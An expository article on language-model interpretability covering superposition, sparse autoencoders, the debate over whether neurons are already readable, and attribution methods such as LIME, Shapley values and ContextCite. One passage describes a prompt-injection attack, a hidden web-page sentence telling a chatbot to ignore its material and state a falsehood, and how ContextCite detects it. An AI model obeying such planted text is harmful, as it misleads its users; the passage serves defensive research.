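To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's coordinates and adds up the results. If only "legal text" is active, reading "legal text" gives 1. Reading "plural subject" gives −0.5, although the text has no plural subject. This interference does no harm if the network sets negative readings to zero, a standard operation in neural networks. Two neurons can therefore hold three features if only one is active at a time. When two are active together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

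The arrangement is worthwhile if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more co-occur in about 3 texts out of 10,000. A network that reserved one neuron for each feature would miss the third feature in 100 texts out of 10,000. A space with thousands of dimensions instead of two has room for far more directions that barely overlap.

The first neuron's activation is 1 for plural subjects and −0.5 for both legal texts and French. Someone who studied only this neuron would find that it responds to all three, but would not see why.

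Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons, but polysemanticity does not imply superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation for it. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single thing the observer has no concept of. A commenter on that post imagines a neuron that tracks entropy. Someone who had never heard of entropy would see its activation rise with temperature, and also when two separate gases mix, and would wrongly conclude that it tracked two different things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models.

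### Undoing the overlap with sparse autoencoders

If networks overlap their features, reading neurons one by one is hopeless, and a researcher must first separate the features. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It takes a vector *x* of activations and computes

*z* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vz* + *c*

The vector *z* has many more numbers than *x*. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* so that *x̂* is close to *x* and only a few numbers in *z* are nonzero. In the example above, *x* would have two numbers and *z* would have three. A good autoencoder would find the three directions, and each number in *z* would stand for one feature.

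Researchers can also try to replace parts of the model with such networks. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) did this for the attention and feed-forward parts of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, using a variant called a transcoder. In the part of attention that decides which tokens to look at, only about 10 to 20 features were active per token, which is few enough that a person could hope to read through them.

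But they are then reading the substitute, which may not match the original. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model's predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In an episode about the interpretability startup Goodfire, the podcast Latent Space also discussed why autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained directly on the activations at detecting things such as hallucinations and harmful intent.

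Sparse autoencoders also assume that each feature has a fixed direction and that its strength is the length along that direction. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths, which suggests that knowing a feature's direction is not enough to know its meaning. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered toward one task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated one. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires a basic unit of meaning to explain the model's activity accurately and to stay clear as the text changes, and concludes that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet these requirements.

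### The "already clean" dispute

Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In an essay of October 15, 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, wrote that this interpretation was wrong. If the network had stored the car feature in dog neurons, later neurons should recover it, but none do. The neuron for cats and cars apparently responds to a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

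Cammarata attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1 to its design. The last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After the network was given improvements that other researchers had invented to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with no change in network size or training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the unrelated things that superposition would predict.

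In the essay, Cammarata counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as two separate "poles." In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main function, around 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

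How much this figure means depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that neurons grow offshoots during training, as a branch grows twigs. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. This history explains the neuron's responses, but someone who saw only the finished model could fairly say that it has two jobs. Another neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how such weak activations are treated and how "one thing" is defined, and asks readers not to rely on it too heavily. In an early test, some "unrelated jobs" of a neuron for the *Titanic* were places where the next word was "boat", which the researchers' tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

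On November 10, Goodfire published a more technical companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. For a model with a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise typically makes the true token about 6% less probable than before.

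The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each one in plain English. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- *Predicting.* Given only the description, a second model distinguished passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- *Simulating.* A model guessed the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where it fired strongly. Putting these guesses in place of a silenced neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
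- *Writing.* A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Few random passages mention Colorado, so a description as loose as "places in America" would do quite well for a neuron that responds to Colorado. The other two tests are harder, so they are better evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons do. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that are truly polysemantic, meaning they have more than one meaning, such as a Colorado neuron that occasionally has to do with tornadoes.

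Researchers outside Goodfire have also returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause an output. This weakens the main reason for training sparse autoencoders as a substitute for neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state, and a method called the J-lens translates that vector into words. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

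One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It contributes when the model names the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look as polysemantic as the neuron for cats and cars, but it adds "John" to the output both times. An older automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. Some neurons may therefore have looked unreadable because people examined only their inputs. The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, though, because a neuron that contributes only one concept at a time can still contribute different concepts in different texts.

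### Objections

One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but others were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's account of the MIT Technology Review article. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

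Potts's complaint applies less well since the companion study, which included real tests, but that study tested sparsity on only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai allowed each model's loss to rise by the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons had to stay on for each token.

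| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As the models grow, they need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number in use still rose steeply. The falling share helps someone who wants to know what a typical neuron does, because most neurons can be ignored at any moment. But accounting for everything behind a prediction gets harder, because that depends more on the number of neurons in use. The largest Gemma 3 model needs around 1.4 million neuron activations for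 the five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet". A single choice, such as the one between "are" and "is", may depend on far fewer, because the count covers the activations needed to keep the model's predictions good in general.

The 92.2% figure from Tigges and colleagues also excludes one expert that works on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, it kept about 18% of the model's active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% with a better way of choosing which to keep. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens among the experts. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead. This check has not yet been done on Goodfire's model, and inneratom-ai also plans to test the 90% estimate directly.

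The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that people want to understand models largely to predict how they will behave in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that hold on familiar text are of limited value. The post suggests trying gibberish, odd tokens known to confuse models, patterns a model has to learn on the spot, and prompts written to get around its safety training. A neuron that means "Colorado" on ordinary web pages may do something else on such text.

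Some studies contradict the optimists. *do we need sparsity afterall*, which describes its results as highly experimental, reports that most feed-forward neurons in the small model Gemma-2-2B are polysemantic and active much of the time. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is old and newer designs are cleaner, but that objection is much weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a newer model.

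Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability. Latent Space reported that its customers include the Japanese company Rakuten. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest makes replication by people outside the company more valuable, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. So far, outsiders have supported the general claim that neurons are more readable than researchers used to think, but nobody outside Goodfire has confirmed the 90% figure.

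### Readable neurons and an understood model

People would still not know how a model works even if the 90% figure were right and every neuron in the model had a short, accurate description.

Neurons perform only part of a language model's computation. In the cabinet sentence, attention has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to a later position, and attention has no neurons. Even a perfect catalog of neurons might show one that responds to plural nouns and another that raises the score of "are" but omit the step between them. The circuit for quotation marks was convincing because Gao and colleagues could follow the signal the whole way, including through attention.

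Features may also overlap more in the hidden states than in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the hidden states but not in the neurons of the feed-forward networks. Linsefors argues that the hidden states need compression much more, and that overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons while people who study hidden states still have to deal with overlapping features.

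Neurons also act together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts readable even though they are spread out. But reading a fact still requires someone to read all of those neurons and work out how their contributions combine. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

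Nobody could read a whole phrase table in the old translation systems either, but looking up the one entry behind a strange word was often enough. Readable neurons may be useful in the same limited way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons did better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in a model, without first having to understand the rest of the model.

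## What does changing the input reveal about an answer?

A person who cannot see a model's neurons can still perturb its input and compare the outputs. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting explanations local because each concerns a single decision. Many of the methods are also model-agnostic, meaning that they need no access to the model's internals and work equally well on a decision tree or a chatbot.

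Changing the input usually produces an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Two sound methods can give the same word very different scores.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method, called occlusion or leave-one-out, removes one word and measures how far the output moves:

score of word *i* = *f*(whole text) − *f*(text without word *i*)

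Here *f* is the number the researcher wants to explain, such as the probability of a label. A text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs of the model. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) calls occlusion "a true black-box method" because it uses only the model's predictions.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied erasure to networks that judge the sentiment of film reviews. As one would hope, erasing words like "masterpiece" and "dreadful" hurt performance most. The words whose removal improved performance were more informative. One network did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive review, without "bonehead". It had apparently taken the word as an insult to the film, and a developer can learn from this what kind of sentence the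 network gets wrong.

Deleting "keys" from "The keys to the cabinet" leaves "The to the cabinet", and a model may react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing word. Researchers sometimes put a placeholder in the gap instead. Harbecke has a language model suggest words that fit the gap and averages the output over those words. The score now measures how much "keys" favors "are" compared with other nouns that could take its place, such as "door" or "back".

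Even when the grammar causes no trouble, the scores can look strange. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a two-word text as follows:

| Words present | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

Deleting "not" changes the text's sentiment from 1 to −2, so "not" gets a score of 1 − (−2) = 3. Deleting "bad" changes the sentiment from 1 to −1, so "bad" gets a score of 2. The two scores add up to 5, although the sentiment of the whole text is 1.

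### LIME: fitting a line to random deletions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes many words at once. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model, in which each word that is present adds a fixed amount to the output.

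In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* with the lowest value of

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The sum runs over the copies *z*. Each copy has weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. To keep the explanation short, *g* may use only a limited number of words. The score of each of these words is the amount *g* assigns to it.

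Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right about 94% of posts it had not seen in training, so most people would have trusted it. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message header. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it classify posts from anywhere else.

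LIME's scores depend on how sharply the weights fall as more words are deleted. "Not bad" has only two words, so we can use all four versions of it. If all four have equal weight, the best linear model gives "not" a score of 1 and "bad" a score of 0. If the full text has weight 1, the two single words 0.5 each and the empty text 0.1, the scores become 2.2 and 1.2. As the weight of the empty text shrinks toward zero, they approach 3 and 2, the scores we get by deleting one word at a time.

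The linear model can also fit badly. With equal weights, it misses each of the four sentiment scores by 1, because no fixed amount for "not" can be right both with and without "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too non-linear for any linear explanation to be faithful, even for inputs close to the original text. A user can measure how well the linear model fits and distrust its word scores when the fit is poor.

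### Shapley values: averaging over all orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a text, the words are the members and the model's output is the earnings. The method starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and credits each word with the change in output it causes. That change depends on which words are already there, so the method averages each word's credit over every possible order of adding them. Each word keeps its original position in the sentence regardless of when it is added.

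For "not bad" there are two orders:

- If "not" comes first, it changes the score from 0 to −1, a change of −1. Adding "bad" then changes it from −1 to 1, a change of +2.
- If "bad" comes first, it changes the score from 0 to −2, a change of −2. Adding "not" then changes it from −2 to 1, a change of +3.

The Shapley value of "not" is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, and that of "bad" is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The general formula is

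φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of words that leaves out word *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in the model's output *v* when *i* is added to the words in *S*.

Exact values require the model's output for every set of words. Each word is either present or absent, so *n* words form 2ⁿ sets, and every set has a weight above zero in the formula. Without some assumption about the model, we can't skip any of them, because the words in an untested set could interact as "not" and "bad" do in "not bad". Five words take 32 runs, twenty take over a million, and a hundred would take about 10³⁰.

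In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the weights are chosen correctly. For a copy with *k* of the *n* words left, the weight must be

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *n*. The weight is infinite for the empty text and for the full text, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. It is also large when nearly all or nearly none of the words are left. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

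Lundberg and Lee also give a reason to prefer Shapley values, which are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty text, absent words get zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The first property is useful for dividing an output into shares. For instance, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that take both text and images. It uses Shapley values to divide their answers between the words of the question and the pieces of the picture, to measure how far the models rely on the question alone.

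### Why both sets of scores are right

For "not bad", deletion gives "not" 3 and "bad" 2, while Shapley values give them 1 and 0. Splitting the final score into three parts shows where the difference comes from. "Not" contributes −1 by itself and "bad" contributes −2, which would make −3. The actual score is 1, so the combination must contribute 4.

Deleting either word removes the combination, so deletion attributes the combination's full effect of 4 to each word, giving scores of −1 + 4 = 3 and −2 + 4 = 2. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving −1 + 2 = 1 and −2 + 2 = 0.

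Deleting a word shows how the output would change if that word were missing from the text as it stands, which is what an editor deciding whether to cut it needs to know. Shapley values measure each word's fair share of the total. "Bad" gets 0 because the amount it lowers the sentiment on its own cancels out the amount it raises it after "not". The word is still relevant to the model's output, since cutting it would lower the sentiment from 1 to −1.

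Neither pair of scores reveals the 4. To capture effects like this, some newer methods score combinations of words as well as single words. *SPEX* (2025) does so for inputs with more than 1,000 parts, and avoids testing every combination by assuming that only a few matter. It can fail when this assumption is wrong, and it needs tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports needing only a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when several words matter as a group, smaller groups among them usually matter too. It also reproduced the outputs of language models 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. So combinations of words matter in real models too, and lists of single-word scores leave out something substantial.

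### The smallest edit that flips the answer

A researcher can look for a small change to the input that produces a different answer, instead of scoring every word. Such edits explain why the model gave one answer rather than a specific alternative, which is often what people want to know when they ask why.

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) define a contrastive edit as one that turns a text *x*, for which the model *f* answers *p*, into a text *x*′, for which *f* answers *q*. The edit should also be small, which they measure as the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the length of the original. In one of their examples, a model reads a letter and answers that Ann will travel "by train". Changing "the train station" to "your home on foot", along with one other word, makes the model answer "on foot".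 Making it answer "by car" would require a different edit, which would give a different explanation.

Their program masks the words that seem to matter most and has a second language model fill the gaps with text that suits a different answer. It then searches for the smallest share of words it can mask and still change the first model's answer. Choosing the words requires access to the first model's internals, but anyone who can run that model can check the edited text. The edits flipped the answer for every film review tested and changed about 17% of the words on average. For multiple-choice reading questions, they flipped 91.5% of the answers and changed about 33% of the words. When a third of the words have changed, it is hard to tell which changes flipped the answer.

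### From "keys" to "key"

The cabinet sentence allows a much smaller edit. Change "The keys to the cabinet" to "The key to the cabinet", and see what happens to the odds of "are" against "is", meaning the probability of "are" divided by that of "is". Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of such edits in several language models. In our example, their measure is

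total effect = (odds after "keys" / odds after "key") − 1

Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 after "keys" and 1 to 10 after "key". The edit divides the odds by 200, and the total effect is that ratio minus one, or 199. If the edit made no difference, the total effect would be 0.

The test used 300 sentence beginnings for each of several sentence types. In control models with random weights, the effect was always close to zero. In GPT-2, it was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size, when the verb came right after the subject. It was smaller when a phrase like "behind the cars" separated the subject from the verb. Larger models did not consistently show larger effects. These figures are averages of ratios, so a few sentences with extreme odds can raise them a lot.

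A large effect shows that the first noun's number influences the choice of verb, because nothing else in the text has changed. A model that only matched the nearest noun, or always preferred "is" to the same degree, would show no effect.

Like a correct "are", however, a large effect does not show that the model has found the subject and not just the first noun.

A large effect also doesn't mean that the model gets both sentences right. If the odds fell from 1,000:1 to 5:1, the total effect would still be 199, but the model would give "The key to the cabinet are" a higher probability than "The key to the cabinet is". *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) avoids this problem by counting a sentence as passed only if the model gives the right verb the higher probability in both the singular and the plural version.

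Finlayson and colleagues also point out that tests of the output don't reveal how a model arrives at the right form or which of its parts are responsible. To study that, they changed the activations of individual neurons.

### When the answer is a long text

The choice between "are" and "is" gives the researcher an obvious number to measure. A chatbot's answer is harder to measure because it may be several paragraphs long and worded differently each time. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) notes that a different random seed can change the generated word and therefore the entire explanation, and that some words, such as "the", are hardly worth explaining.

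One solution is to keep the original answer fixed and ask how probable the model finds it after the input has changed. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log *p*(answer) = Σ log *p*(token *i* | input, earlier tokens of the answer)

A researcher interested in one sentence of the answer adds up only that sentence's tokens. The earlier part of the answer stays in place, which can hide the input's influence. If the model has already written that the keys are on the table, it can repeat this later without using the document it came from.

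This requires a model that reports probabilities for a given text, and many commercial services return only the text they generate. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method for that case. It samples a set of answers to the original prompt, replaces one token with a similar one, and samples another set. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with the same meaning count as similar even if they are worded differently. If the new answers differ from the original ones more than the original ones differ from each other, the token mattered. In one illustration, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person involved, which should have been irrelevant.

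The result depends on which replacements the method tries. Replacing "keys" with "locks" keeps the plural, but replacing it with "key" does not, so the same token could seem unimportant in one test and decisive in the other.

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute changes in several language models' accuracy to 100 adjectives in prompts. These scores describe an adjective's general effect on a model's performance and don't explain any individual answer.

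### Whole sentences and documents

Long inputs are better explained in units larger than tokens. A chatbot that answers from search results may receive tens of thousands of tokens, and the user mostly wants to know which document or sentence an answer came from. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) combines token scores into sentence scores, but notes that perturbation methods can remove the whole sentence instead. The two approaches can give different results. For example, the deletion scores for "not" and "bad" add up to 5, but removing both words together changes the sentiment by only 1.

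Researchers call this task context attribution. The best-known method is ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. It resembles LIME but deletes whole sentences:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences from the context, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability *p* of the original answer, or of a chosen statement in it, with the sentences that remain.
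3. Convert *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. After a number of such runs, fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used 32 runs. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because many sets of weights would fit equally well. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets most weights to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked that assumption by removing sentences one at a time, and found that usually only a handful changed the answer's probability by a factor of two or more.

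The ContextCite paper tested its method on summarization and question answering with two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, the method matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time and adding up attention weights. Attention did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi, so it isn't a reliable substitute for changing the input.

ContextCite also found planted instructions. An attacker can add a hidden sentence to a web page, telling a chatbot to ignore its other material and make a false claim. A reader couldn't tell from the answer alone where the false claim came from, but when such an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

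Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this kind of attribution contributive because it looks for the text that caused a statement. Corroborative attribution looks for text that supports the statement, as a source cited in a footnote would. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, no source supports it, but contributive attribution can still find the misread sentence.

### Cost and accuracy in 2026

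Removing one token at a time is simple but slow, since a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs 100,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that far fewer can be enough. Their algorithm estimates all the deletion scores to within an error proportional to ε, with a number of runs that grows in proportion to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This expression does not include the prompt's length. They also proved that, for methods of this type, no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

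Their algorithm weakens tokens gradually instead of deleting them. It estimates the effect of larger weakening from random combinations of tokens and the model's gradients, which show how the output responds when every token is weakened slightly at once. The proof assumes that the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions among many tokens have little effect. Liaw and colleagues found evidence for this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, and their estimates for that model were accurate on a simple retrieval task. But each run takes more compute than an ordinary one, and the method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

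*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four attribution methods on Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. One of its tests removes random parts of the context and checks whether each method's scores correctly rank the effects on the answer's probability. The result is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for one no better than chance.

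| Method | How it works | Result across three models and three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Fits a linear model to random removals | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| AttriBoT | Approximates removing one part at a time | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| TracLLM | Searches long contexts, using removal scores | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | Computes Shapley-style scores from hidden states | 0.11 to 0.56 |

As with "not bad", the best method depends on the question. The test above favors ContextCite because ContextCite fits its scores to random removals. On a different test, which removes only the top-ranked part, AttriBoT did better on Qwen3-8B. Removing its first choice lowered the log-probability of the answer 1.6 to 2 times as much as removing ContextCite's.

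Trinh and colleagues focused mainly on facts that a model has already learned. They gave the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages. Three of the six came from a collection of documents on which the researchers later trained the models further. After this training, the methods ranked the passages quite differently, with agreement between the old and new rankings of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this may be reshuffling among passages that were about equally useful. But three of the methods also gave lower scores overall, as one would expect if the models now depended less on the passages they were given.

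A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, or that the model would have known the answer without it. The scores could not distinguish these cases. When Trinh and colleagues used them to predict which passages came from the training documents, the best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model already knows what a passage says. That seems too harsh, because if removing a passage doesn't change the answer, a low score correctly describes the effect of removing it. But it would be a mistake to conclude from a low score that the passage doesn't support the answer, and to delete it from the list of sources a reader might want to check.

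## When does changing the input give a misleading explanation?

Deleting a word shows whether the model's output changes, but people can misinterpret the result. They may conclude that the word was important when the model was only reacting to garbled text, or that a word with an importance score of zero had no effect.

### Gaps the model has never seen

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a network gave the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. When a padding marker replaced the second comma, the probability fell to 0.890. The odds fell from about 47:1 to 8:1, which makes the comma look like strong evidence that the reviewer liked the film. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the marker, because networks tend to be less confident about inputs unlike their training data.

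Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that there is a problem but think people usually describe it badly. For a given trained model, replacing the comma is clearly what lowered its confidence. But the size of the drop may depend on things that readers of an explanation don't expect. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a researcher explains each judgment by replacing the word with a mask marker. Each word's score is then the model's output for the word minus its output for the marker. The sentiment training included no markers, so the output for the marker depends on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. A different random start could shift every word's score, even if the model learned the same things about the words.

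Such gaps can strongly affect language models. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) altered film-review sentences and measured the probability that Gemma-2b, a small Google model, assigned to the results. They counted a text as abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. They tested two versions of the model, one with extra training on the reviews and a general one that follows instructions, as a chatbot does. The ranges below cover three attribution methods for choosing which words to change.

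| What happened to the chosen words | Abnormal texts, instruction-following version | Abnormal texts, version trained on the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 20% to 81% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| Replaced with a mask marker | 93% to 99% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" marker | 97% to 99.8% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| Hidden from attention | 63% to 81% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Replaced with words from another language model | 1% to 11% | 0.4% to 2% |

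The older worry about unnatural inputs therefore applies to the version that most resembles a chatbot, but hardly at all to the specialized one. Deleting part of the input disrupts the model less than replacing it with a marker, but still disrupts it considerably.

### Filling the gap with likely words

The last row of the table suggests a repair, which is to put other words in the gap, as Harbecke did. Kim and colleagues get these words from BERT, a Google language model that predicts missing words. They replace the output for the text with a gap by an average:

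p(positive | gap) = Σ p(positive | text with *w* in the gap) × p(*w* | rest of the text)

The sum runs over the possible words *w*. BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 entries, so the method saves time by skipping words with a probability below 1 in 100,000. In the example, replacing the comma with "a" leaves the review at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers the review to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a low probability, so it has little weight in the average. Across 500 explanations, words that people had labeled neutral had an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when padding was used.

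The averaged score also depends on how predictable the word was. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.95 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 0.05 when the first noun is singular. If the language model that fills the gap gives a plural noun a 20% chance, the average probability of "are" is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, and "keys" gets a score of 0.95 − 0.23 = 0.72. If earlier text makes a plural noun 90% likely, the average rises to 0.86 and the score falls to 0.09. The model relies on the noun just as much in both cases, but the second score makes "keys" look nearly irrelevant.

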